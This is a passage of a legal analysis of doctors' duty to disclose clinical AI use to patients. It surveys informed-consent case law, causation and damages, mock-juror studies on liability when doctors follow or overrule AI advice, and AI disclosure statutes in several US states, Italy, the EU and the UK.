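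Most AI tools fit less easily into this line of cases. Doctors usually adopt them at least partly to improve care, and a tool that improves care and cuts costs doesn't clearly set the doctor's interests against the patient's. Cohen considers whether an AI system that nobody can explain disrupts a doctor's reasoning as money does, but finds the comparison forced. The AI supplements or replaces the doctor's reasoning without giving her a motive to act against the patient.

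A tool that uses cost data can also harm patients even when nobody intends to save money at their expense. Cohen describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs and used them as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Few doctors could have known of this problem before the researchers found it, so a duty to disclose conflicts of interest would not have helped.

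Even where *Moore* applies, it requires the doctor to disclose the interest. She could tell the prostate patient that the hospital earns more if he has surgery without telling him that an AI system recommended it.

### When the patient asks

Johnson and Duttry both said they asked about their surgeon's experience and received an exaggerated answer. In Pennsylvania, the majority held that the question made no difference to Duttry's consent claim, because the test of what is material is objective and can't depend on how inquisitive a patient is. A dissenting judge, Russell Nigro, could not see how her consent was informed when the surgeon had done nine operations and his answer implied about 60.

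The majority said that a patient in Duttry's position might sue for misrepresentation instead. Pennsylvania's legislature then went further. Its 2002 malpractice reform, the MCARE Act, allows a consent claim against a doctor who knowingly misrepresents their credentials, training or experience. A false statement about AI does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

New Jersey's highest court divided the claims differently in *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002), allowing a claim for lack of informed consent but not one for deceit. The patient alleged that his surgeon had misrepresented his experience and credentials. The court quoted Lundmark's definition of ghost surgery to explain that *Perna* did not help the patient because this surgeon had performed the operation himself.

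A doctor who falsely denies using AI therefore takes a legal risk in all of these states, although the name of the claim may differ. Gerke also treats a direct question as an exception to the general rule that doctors have no duty to disclose AI. The professional-practice standard may not protect the doctor either, because it may be hard to find an expert who would defend lying about AI. Even Kokemoor's own experts testified that they would disclose their level of experience to a patient who asked.

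The exception helps only patients who know to ask, and Cohen expects few will until the technology is better known. Even when a patient asks, the doctor may not know the answer. A surgeon, for example, may be unsure whether software helped write a radiologist's report, and she doesn't mislead the patient if she says she doesn't know.

A doctor who gives a number should be careful that it answers the patient's question. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought it fair for Johnson to use statistics against Kokemoor partly because Kokemoor had chosen to explain her risk in statistics. The tool in the earlier screening example is right about 92 percent of the people it screens. If a doctor told this to a patient the tool had flagged, she would probably think she almost certainly had the disease, when her chance of having it was about 10 percent.

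### The Algorithmic Disclosure Rule

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, uses cases about who provides care to argue for a general duty to disclose the use of AI. It begins with a patient whose doctor tells her that an MRI found no tumor. Weeks later, she learns that an algorithm ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that using nonhuman judgment is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*, because courts already treat the decision-maker's identity and role as important when surgeons swap places, trainees take part or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan.

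Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would require doctors to acknowledge AI when it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision rather than serving as a background tool. Doctors would not have to explain how the AI works, and patients would gain no right to veto its use or insist on care from humans alone. Rodriguez suggests that professional guidance, hospital policies, product labels and patient decision aids could help put the rule into practice.

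This makes the rule a form of notification. It would be easy to follow, and the MRI patient would learn something she could not otherwise find out, but she would not learn how often the tool errs or what kinds of errors it makes.

The MRI patient would also be a difficult test case. Her doctor proposed no treatment, and most US courts treat a missed diagnosis as ordinary malpractice. The prostate patient is a better test case because he agreed to an operation on the AI's advice.

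The most obvious objection to extending these rules is that AI is an instrument. Doctors don't tell patients which machine analyzed their blood, and the cases on substitute surgeons all concern people. Rodriguez replies in effect that AI can shape a radiologist's judgment by flagging abnormalities and anchoring first impressions, and the evidence on automation bias supports this. But a faulty blood test can also mislead a doctor, so influencing a doctor's judgment isn't enough to make AI a decision-maker rather than an instrument.

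*Hurley* partly answers this objection. Kirk and Bowen argued that Bowen had merely assisted as "an extension of Physician's hands", which is close to calling him an instrument. The Oklahoma Supreme Court still held that Kirk should have disclosed Bowen's involvement, and it distinguished people who perform significant surgical tasks from auxiliary staff. A court could similarly ask how much of the diagnostic work an AI system did, without deciding whether software can make decisions. Still, Bowen was a person whose qualifications Hurley could have weighed before agreeing to let him operate.

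In some cases, the duty to disclose applies even if AI isn't seen as a decision-maker. If a doctor signs an AI's output without forming her own view, the patient can complain that she didn't provide the judgment he expected. Perna's claim against Pirozzi was similar, since Pirozzi was at fault for not operating, regardless of who took his place.

Courts have also occasionally required disclosure about equipment. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a hospital moved a badly injured child between floors on a ventilator that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. The machine failed, and the child died soon afterwards. A Utah appeal court held that a hospital that authorizes unfamiliar equipment has its own duty to obtain informed consent. Cohen notes that few courts have built on this decision, but it could support disclosure of an AI tool that a hospital has barely tested.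 It would also place the duty on the hospital, which probably knows more about the tool than the doctor does.

The premise matters most when a radiologist reads a scan herself with the help of a well-tested AI system. She has given the patient her own judgment, and the tool may have made an error less likely. Rodriguez's rule could still require her to mention the AI if it played a meaningful part. To justify that, a court would have to accept that the AI shared in the decision in a way that a blood analyzer does not, and that the patient had a right to know this even if the AI made the patient's care safer. Most courts hold that a surgeon's own inexperience is irrelevant to consent, so they seem unlikely to go that far.

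## What must a patient prove, and does it matter that the AI disagreed?

To win a consent claim, a patient must prove both that her doctor should have told her about the AI and that the doctor's silence caused her injury. To prove the second, she usually has to show that she would have refused or postponed the treatment if she had known.

### Would the patient have decided differently?

Courts in most US states ask what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. *Canterbury* and *Cobbs* both adopted this objective test because the judges distrusted hindsight. By the time of the trial, the patient has suffered the complication, and hardly any patient would then testify that they would have gone ahead anyway.

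Some states, including Oklahoma, instead ask what this particular patient would have decided. English courts also use this subjective test, but they don't simply take the patient's word. Mrs. Duce, for example, would have lost even if her doctors had been obliged to warn her of chronic pain. According to the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), there was "abundant evidence" that a warning would not have changed her mind. Her medical notes recorded that she insisted on a hysterectomy and would not consider other treatments.

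German law is more favorable to patients. The doctor must prove that she gave the required information. If she can't, she may still argue that the patient would have agreed anyway. The patient can counter this by plausibly showing that full information would have left him genuinely torn. He doesn't have to prove which way he would have decided.

Suppose the prostate patient's doctor had also told him that an AI system had analyzed his record and recommended surgery, and that she agreed with it. A prudent man would probably still have had the operation, and the second opinion might have reassured him. Under the subjective test, he could testify that he would never have trusted software, but a jury might doubt this unless he had said something similar before the operation. Cohen's patient whose brother died in an accident involving AI would be more believable.

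Information about the tool's errors is more likely to change a decision. If the man had learned that one in five of the tool's recommendations for surgery was wrong for men like him, active surveillance might have become the prudent choice. The error rate could matter to him because his two options were close in value. It would rarely change the decision of a patient with a burst appendix.

England relaxes the rules on causation for some patients. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon failed to warn Carole Chester that an operation on her back carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of serious nerve damage. He operated competently, but the damage occurred. Chester said that if she had been warned, she would have taken more advice first and so would not have had the operation that day, but she did not claim that she would never have had it. The risk would have been the same on any other day. The House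 of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still found for her by three votes to two. The majority thought that the duty to warn would otherwise be worthless to patients who could not honestly say they would never have agreed. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, compared her argument to a gambler's claim that he would have come back to the casino a week later if he had known the odds at roulette.

The prostate patient could similarly say that he would have sought a second opinion if he had known about the AI. But Chester's surgeon had failed to mention the injury she suffered, while the prostate patient's doctor had warned him about incontinence. He would have to argue that the undisclosed risk was an unnecessary operation, which helps him only if the operation was unnecessary.

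### Does losing the choice earn damages?

A patient may feel wronged even if the treatment went well, but in US negligence law, a doctor who hides a risk that never occurs generally owes no damages. *Perna* allowed damages for distress, but that claim was for battery.

English courts also refuse to award damages for lost autonomy alone. In *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), the family of a man who died after a heart valve procedure asked for a separate sum for his loss of autonomy, on top of damages for his suffering, but the Court of Appeal refused. Lord Hoffmann had considered a modest award of this kind in *Chester*, but thought the amount would be hard to set and the lawsuits would cost too much for the sums involved.

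Italian law is more generous to patients. Italy's highest civil court treats self-determination as an interest separate from health, so a patient can sometimes recover damages for losing the choice even if the treatment did no physical harm. She still has to prove that the loss had serious consequences for her, which may be difficult if the only thing left out was a brief disclosure about software.

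### When the doctor follows the AI

Suppose the AI recommended surgery, the doctor followed that recommendation, and the man's cancer really was dangerous. The operation removes the cancer but leaves him incontinent. He has almost no claim in the United States or the UK, because the advice was right, he knew incontinence was a risk, and he would probably have chosen surgery even if he had known about the AI.

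Now suppose the AI was wrong, because the cancer was growing so slowly that surveillance would have been safe. If a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake, the patient can sue for ordinary malpractice without having to prove what he would have done with more information. Berz describes several situations in which following an AI may be negligent. The doctor may have used the tool outside its intended scope or ignored other clinical evidence that contradicted it. Some imaging tools highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the result, and a doctor should investigate if those parts have nothing to do with the suspected disease. If a mistake could be fatal and the doctor can't tell why the tool produced its output, she may need to check it by conventional methods.

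The consent claim matters most when the doctor reasonably relied on the AI and it was wrong. The man has no malpractice claim, but he can argue that she should have told him how often the AI is wrong. Berz thinks a tool's known weakness in the patient's subgroup may be a material risk under *Montgomery*. The answer may be different if the tool hasn't been tested on that subgroup and nobody knows of a problem. Berz's view is narrower than Cohen's suggestion that doctors might tell patients about gaps in the training data. Causation is also easier to prove, because a known high error rate is more likely to change a patient's mind than a warning that data are missing.

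### When the doctor overrules the AI

In the third case, the AI correctly recommends surveillance. The doctor disagrees, recommends surgery without mentioning the AI's advice, and the man becomes incontinent after an operation he didn't need.

Causation is much easier to prove here. A prudent man who heard that the software recommended surveillance, the less drastic option, might well have waited or asked another doctor, especially since he could usually have had surgery later. But the patient must still show that his doctor had a duty to tell him what the software recommended. If she never mentioned surveillance, he can argue that she left out a reasonable alternative. In the UK, that argument depends on *McCulloch*.

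Neil McCulloch went into a Scottish hospital twice with chest pains, and the same cardiologist saw him each time. She did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug or discuss one with him because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after his second discharge, and doctors recorded pericarditis as a cause. His family lost their case because a responsible body of doctors agreed with the cardiologist that the drug was not a reasonable option for him.

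The UK Supreme Court illustrated its rule with a diagnosis that has ten possible treatments, each supported by responsible doctors. If a doctor decides only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors agrees, she need not mention the other six. She must explain all four, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The judges thought any other rule would force doctors to discuss treatments they considered unsuitable and would overload patients with information.

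Heywood and Miola (2025), in *Back to the future?*, argue that the court failed to separate working out which treatments might help, which takes medical skill, from deciding whether a patient should hear about them, which does not. They prefer the test that McCulloch's family proposed. A court would consider whether a reasonable patient, or this particular patient, would find the alternative treatment significant, and whether the doctor knew or should have known that her profession considered it reasonable. A doctor who disagreed with her colleagues could briefly explain why.

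Other critics object to how much the decision leaves to doctors. Hobson (2024), in *Still No(,) More Bolam Please*, calls the decision's use of the Bolam test "overly deferential". Stanley and Forsberg (2024), in *Disappointingly clinical*, argue that the decision splits the duty to disclose into artificial parts, though they think it may be reconcilable with *Montgomery*.

The court's reasoning is most convincing when a treatment would be dangerous for the patient, and less so when other competent doctors would offer it to her, because she can't seek a second opinion about an option she has never heard of. Heywood and Miola note that under *McCulloch* a doctor must discuss an alternative if the patient asks about it, but this mainly helps patients who already know what to ask.

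Under *McCulloch*, the AI's recommendation has little effect on which options a doctor must mention. If surveillance is a reasonable option for the man, his doctor must mention it whatever the AI recommended. She doesn't have to mention it just because the AI recommended it, if she has ruled it out and a responsible body of doctors agrees. The doctor in the court's example could leave out six treatments that other doctors supported, so she could presumably also leave out one that was recommended only by software.

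However, courts can reject a medical opinion that has no logical basis, under *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). The AI's advice could matter here if the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had endorsed the tool for this kind of decision. Berz would then expect a doctor who departed from the tool's advice to have a clinical reason.

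If the doctor did present surveillance as an option, the man knew about both treatments and lacked only the AI's opinion of them. That opinion isn't a treatment, so it isn't an alternative under *McCulloch* or the critics' test. He could argue instead that it was evidence of a risk that surgery was unnecessary. But under *Duce*, medical experts address which risks the doctor should have known about. A doctor who had good reason to think the AI was mistaken could say that its output revealed no such risk.

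The patient might do better in a US state that follows *Canterbury*, where he could ask a jury to find that the disagreement was material. The doctor would reply that she also doesn't tell patients about every colleague who would have advised something else. This is a fair reply if the AI is often wrong about such cases, but not if she knows that it is usually right when it disagrees with her.

Berz doubts that patients can arbitrate between a doctor and an AI when they are not equipped to assess either. For high-stakes decisions such as cancer treatment, Berz suggests that a hospital might automatically send some disagreements to a human reviewer. Another possibility is to tell the patient about both recommendations, with enough support to make the discussion useful. Patients already have to choose between doctors who disagree, so the difficulty doesn't seem to justify always withholding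 the AI's disagreement from them.

The man may also never find out that the AI disagreed, because not every doctor will follow the FSMB's advice to document such disagreements. Berz argues that English courts could hold missing records against a hospital that had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court viewed the worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court did not hold a missing call log against the defendant because nobody had a duty to preserve it. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would strengthen a patient's argument in the EU.

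### Is an AI-assisted reading a reasonable alternative?

A patient might also complain that her doctor didn't use AI and never told her it was an option. This complaint is becoming more realistic. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

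If the doctor and the AI in these results made their mistakes independently, the AI alone would be right in about 53 of every 100 very hard cases, and the doctor alone in about 6. A patient who knew this would want to hear about a disagreement between them. But the mistakes are probably not independent, since some cases are hard for everyone, and a doctor who has seen the AI's answer and rejects it may have noticed something the AI missed. Hospitals also usually give such cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has planned a hospital study.

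Berz quotes a 2019 prediction by Froomkin and colleagues that malpractice law would require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were "demonstrably superior". Berz disagrees because negligence depends on whether a particular doctor acted reasonably with a particular patient, and a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform that doctor.

In Berz's view, a duty to use AI requires regulatory approval, endorsement by a body such as NICE, and enough information about the tool for doctors to judge when to use it. If these are in place, a doctor who doesn't use the tool should have to explain why. She could say that it was unavailable, the patient refused it, or the case was outside its intended use, but "mere unease" would not be enough. Berz would also impose a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor can understand in clinical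 terms why the tool made it. This last condition may be too strict, since an AI with strong results in trials may deserve trust even if nobody can explain how it works, as with aspirin in Cohen's example.

A doctor with no duty to use AI could still have a duty to mention it, because reasonable alternatives include options she would not choose herself. The most helpful English case for the patient is *Birch*, in which the court held that doctors should have discussed a less invasive scan. But under *McCulloch*, professional opinion determines which options are reasonable, and many competent doctors still work without AI. A UK doctor therefore probably does not have to mention an AI-assisted reading, at least until NICE or her specialty recommends it.

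The doctor's position is weaker if she thinks an AI-assisted reading would be better but her hospital hasn't bought the software. Heywood and Miola, drawing on the work of Abeezar Sarela, point out that hospitals sometimes fail to offer a treatment because they lack money, equipment or trained staff. In such cases the doctor has made no clinical judgment against the treatment, so *McCulloch*'s main reason for letting her stay silent doesn't apply. If a nearby hospital has the software and the patient can safely wait, the patient has a good argument that the doctor should have mentioned that option.

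### What mock jurors think

In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) quotes a warning from Medical Protection that a doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting good AI advice or following bad AI advice. Because there are few real cases to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer to about 2,000 US adults. Depending on the version, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's decision harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

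Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added members of the German public and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean participants thought the decision more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
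|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose. Rejecting AI advice to use the high dose, and so giving standard care, did not clearly protect the doctor. Among the US public, the penalty for rejecting standard-dose advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become more tolerant of doctors who overrule AI, though differences between the two samples could also explain some of the change.

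Other experiments concerned a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that when an AI had also missed it, half of the participants sided with the patient. This fell to a third when the researchers told them the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. In the earlier screening example, this rate was about 0.1 percent. Participants were notably more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding.

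How the radiologist worked with the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment with 282 participants in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that fear of liability will discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients will have more unnecessary tests as a result.

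These experiments were about ordinary negligence. None of them varied whether the doctor had told the patient about the AI, and Tacconelli and colleagues told participants to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. The experiments therefore can't show whether silence about AI would make a jury angrier, or whether jurors would believe a patient who said he would have chosen differently. But they suggest that a US patient whose doctor wrongly overruled the AI should consider an ordinary malpractice claim first. Jurors may be willing to blame the doctor for the decision itself, and the patient would not have to prove that the doctor should have told him about the disagreement.

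## Which statutes already require clinicians to disclose AI use?

A Texas statute has required doctors to disclose this use of AI since September 2025. If the prostate patient lived there, he wouldn't have to argue about what a reasonable doctor would say or what a reasonable patient would want to know. Few other places have a law that clearly covers his case, and even the Texas law doesn't require his doctor to tell him how often the AI is wrong.

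### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which is mostly about electronic health records, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to disclose that use to their patients. Permitted uses include recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's medical record. Practitioners must also stay within the scope of their licenses and review all records they create with AI.

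This fits the prostate case almost exactly, because the AI analyzed the man's health record and recommended surgery. His doctor would have to disclose her use of AI whether or not she followed the recommendation. The law is less clear about a surgical risk score, which predicts complications without recommending a treatment.

The law doesn't specify when or how practitioners must disclose their use of AI, or whether they must disclose each use separately. It requires disclosure to "the practitioner's patients", so a clinic could argue that a general notice in its registration papers is enough. The man might then sign a page stating that the clinic uses AI, but not learn that AI had recommended his operation.

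A second Texas law, HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026, and is now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. It requires health care providers to give patients a notice about AI no later than the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be on a web page linked by the provider.

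HB 149 is awkwardly worded. Its disclosure duty applies if AI is "used in relation to" a patient's care, which sounds broad enough to include software that removes noise from an MRI scan. But the content of the notice comes from a rule that requires government agencies to tell people they are *interacting* with AI, and the prostate patient never interacted with any.

Medical associations describe this duty differently. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes a duty to disclose whenever a provider uses AI in a patient's care. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), a Texas Medical Association article, describes a duty that arises when the patient interacts with AI. A cautious doctor would give the notice in both situations.

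Only the state attorney general can sue under HB 149, and only after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. During an investigation, the attorney general can ask a hospital for the metrics it uses to evaluate an AI system and for the system's known limitations. The state can therefore learn much about a tool's errors, but the hospital doesn't have to give patients any of that information.

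### California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic produces with generative AI. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email, stay on screen throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills don't need one.

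A message also needs no disclaimer if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. If the prostate patient's doctor asked a language model to draft a letter explaining why he needed surgery, she could read the letter and send it without mentioning AI. The law wouldn't apply at all to their conversation in her office, because she spoke to him herself.

Texas doctors must review the AI's work and still disclose that they used AI, while California doctors who review a message don't have to. California's exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop patients from mistaking software for a person, but less sense if the aim is to warn them about errors, because reviewers miss some, as the pathologists did in the lung trial.

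No other California law seems to fill this gap. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws on clinical AI, neither of which requires any disclosure to patients. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

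The first law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians who consult AI can still exercise independent judgment. It also forbids these facilities to let AI perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. This could affect IDx-DR, the retinal screening program that works without a clinician. The Medical Board of California holds that AI may not diagnose patients in the state. If screening for retinopathy counts as diagnosis, a clinic may need a clinician to make the final decision.

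The second law is about bias. According to GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and hospitals must try to identify tools that could foreseeably harm patients because of characteristics such as race or sex. Developers must give hospitals information about how they tested these tools, and hospitals must monitor them. This duty begins four days after the federal requirement for model cards ends.

SB 503 could help patients with consent claims even though it doesn't give them any information directly. Under California's material-risk standard, a patient may struggle to prove that her doctor should have known about a tool's weakness. A hospital that monitors its tools for bias is more likely to discover that one misses a quarter of cancers in her demographic group. But it is the hospital or practice that must monitor the tools, and it may never share its findings with her doctor.

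Newsom also vetoed two bills. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, the first would have required hospitals to notify clinicians in writing about AI tools and tell them that they could override a tool's output. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by a clinician, reports that the bill also protected clinicians from retaliation. Newsom objected that this would leave the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. He considered the other bill, SB 903, too broad in its restrictions on AI in mental health care. One would have let AI score a questionnaire but not interpret the result.

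### Illinois, Utah and other states

Illinois is unusual in requiring consent as well as notice. Under a 2025 law on psychotherapy, therapists who record or transcribe a session may use AI for support only if the patient has received written notice and agreed. Therapists may not let AI talk to patients as a therapist would or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They must review and approve any treatment plan AI generates.

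The American Medical Association points out that the law doesn't apply to physicians. A psychologist in Chicago therefore needs a patient's consent before using AI to transcribe their session, but a psychiatrist doesn't need it under this law. The consent requirement also covers only recorded or transcribed sessions, so it has more to do with privacy than with the quality of the advice.

Utah requires doctors and other licensed professionals to prominently disclose the use of generative AI at the start of "high-risk" interactions, such as when the AI collects health information and gives personalized medical advice. The duty applies when the patient deals with the AI directly, so it wouldn't cover the prostate patient.

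A Utah pilot in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions is closer to what this law covers. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorizes each of these renewals. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because it thought renewals required a fresh clinical assessment. A patient might, for instance, have a new blood result that calls for a different dose, and disclosing the use of AI would not tell her how often it overlooks such results.

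Some states have banned AI therapy chatbots rather than require disclosure. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) groups Rhode Island's rules with California's as covering AI use, patient consent and bias. California's recent laws don't require consent, so Rhode Island may have a consent rule as well as its ban.

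### Italy, the EU and the UK

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to know that AI is being used in their care. Article 7 would cover the prostate patient because it isn't limited to generative AI or to direct contact with software. It leaves the final decision to doctors and requires periodic checks of AI systems to reduce errors. But it doesn't give patients a right to the results of those checks, and it sets no deadline for telling them about the AI.

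The EU's AI Act seems at first to go further. Under Article 26(11), organizations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them.

Both articles apply only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public health services, but not ordinary diagnosis. A diagnostic program usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device requiring outside review, not because Annex III lists it. So a patient ranked by software in an emergency department would have these rights, but the prostate patient probably wouldn't.

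EU lawmakers also agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 26(11) therefore doesn't apply yet. The general start date for Article 86 was August 2, 2026, but that article depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems, so patients may not be able to use it before December 2027.

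Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that supply chatbots and similar systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't cover software that only the doctor uses.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must tell them so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 22 also restricts such decisions, and when they use health data, it generally requires explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

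A decision usually falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a doctor reviews the AI's recommendation, though perhaps not if she approves whatever the AI proposes. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. A patient could argue the same about a diagnostic score that his doctor almost always follows.

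The UK has no statute that specifically requires clinicians to tell patients about AI. Its data protection law has rules similar to Article 22, and Parliament rewrote them in 2025. These rules apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they wouldn't usually apply when a doctor considers an AI recommendation and makes her own decision.

### The laws compared

The table includes AB 1979 and SB 503 to show what they leave out. "Not specified" means that the law neither gives patients a right to sue nor rules one out.

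| Law | Trigger | What the patient must learn | Timing | Main exemptions | Penalty | Can the patient sue under it? | Statement of error or accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | That she uses AI | Not specified | None for practitioners | Up to $5,000 if negligent or $25,000 if knowing; license at risk after three violations | Not specified | No |
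| Texas HB 149 | Provider uses AI "in relation to" care | That the patient is interacting with AI | By the first day of treatment | Later notice in emergencies | $10,000–$12,000 if curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not; more if it continues | No | No |
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a clinical message | That AI generated it, and how to reach a person | In the message | Messages a licensed provider has reviewed; administrative messages | Action by licensing bodies | Not specified | No |
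| California AB 1979 (from January 2027) | AI informs or performs clinical work | Nothing | None | Paperwork needing no professional judgment | Action by licensing bodies; injunctions | Not specified | No |
| California SB 503 (from January 2027) | Clinical tool has a foreseeable risk of bias | Nothing | None | Administrative tools | None specified | Not specified | To hospitals only |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapist uses AI with a recorded or transcribed session | That AI will be used; the patient must consent | Before use | Physicians | Up to $10,000 per violation | Not specified | No |
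| Utah SB 226 | Patient has a high-risk interaction with generative AI | That it is AI | At the start | Lower-risk interactions | Administrative fines | No provision for it | No |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Use of AI in health care | That AI is used | Not specified | None | None specified | Possibly, under general liability law | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) (from December 2027) | Annex III system makes or assists a decision | That the system is used | Not specified | Most diagnostic devices | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not under the Act itself | No |
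| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI interacts directly with a person | That it is AI | By the first interaction | Obvious cases | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not under the Act itself | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Adverse decision based on an Annex III system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | Most diagnostic devices | Set by each country | No damages under the Act itself | No |
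| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Significant decision made solely by automated means | That this happens, the logic and the consequences | When data are collected, or on request | Decisions with real human involvement | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Yes, if the breach caused damage | No |

None of these laws requires a doctor to tell a patient how often a tool is wrong. Most of the disclosure laws require notification but not consent. The GDPR's explanation of a system's logic could help a patient challenge a decision, but it might list the factors the system weighs without revealing, for example, that the system misses a quarter of cases in people like him.

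A notice can still help a patient if it prompts them to ask about the tool, since a doctor who answers falsely takes a legal risk. But it will help less if it comes in a stack of forms weeks before the AI produces its recommendation.

### Does breaking one of these laws prove a consent claim?

Most US courts let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant broke a safety statute. This doctrine, called negligence per se, applies only if the statute aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. California's Evidence Code has a similar rule, but it creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

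The prostate patient couldn't use this rule in California, because his doctor spoke to him herself, which doesn't violate AB 3030. In Texas, he would do better to rely on SB 1188 than on HB 149, which states that it does not "provide a basis for" a private lawsuit.

SB 1188 contains no such sentence, so the patient could argue that its disclosure rule exists to help patients make informed decisions. His doctor would reply that the rule belongs to a law about health records, which the attorney general and licensing agencies enforce. Texas courts also don't treat every violation of a statute as negligence. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court refused to base a negligence claim on a criminal law that required people to report child abuse, partly because the law didn't clearly define when someone had to report. SB 1188 is similarly vague about when and how a doctor must disclose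 AI use.

Texas consent law allows a claim for nondisclosure only if the doctor left out "risks or hazards" that could have influenced a reasonable person's decision, and the use of AI isn't obviously a risk or hazard. A state panel also lists the risks that doctors must disclose for many procedures, and a doctor who discloses them properly is presumed not to have been negligent. The prostate patient's doctor could therefore have broken SB 1188 and still have a good defense to the patient's consent claim.

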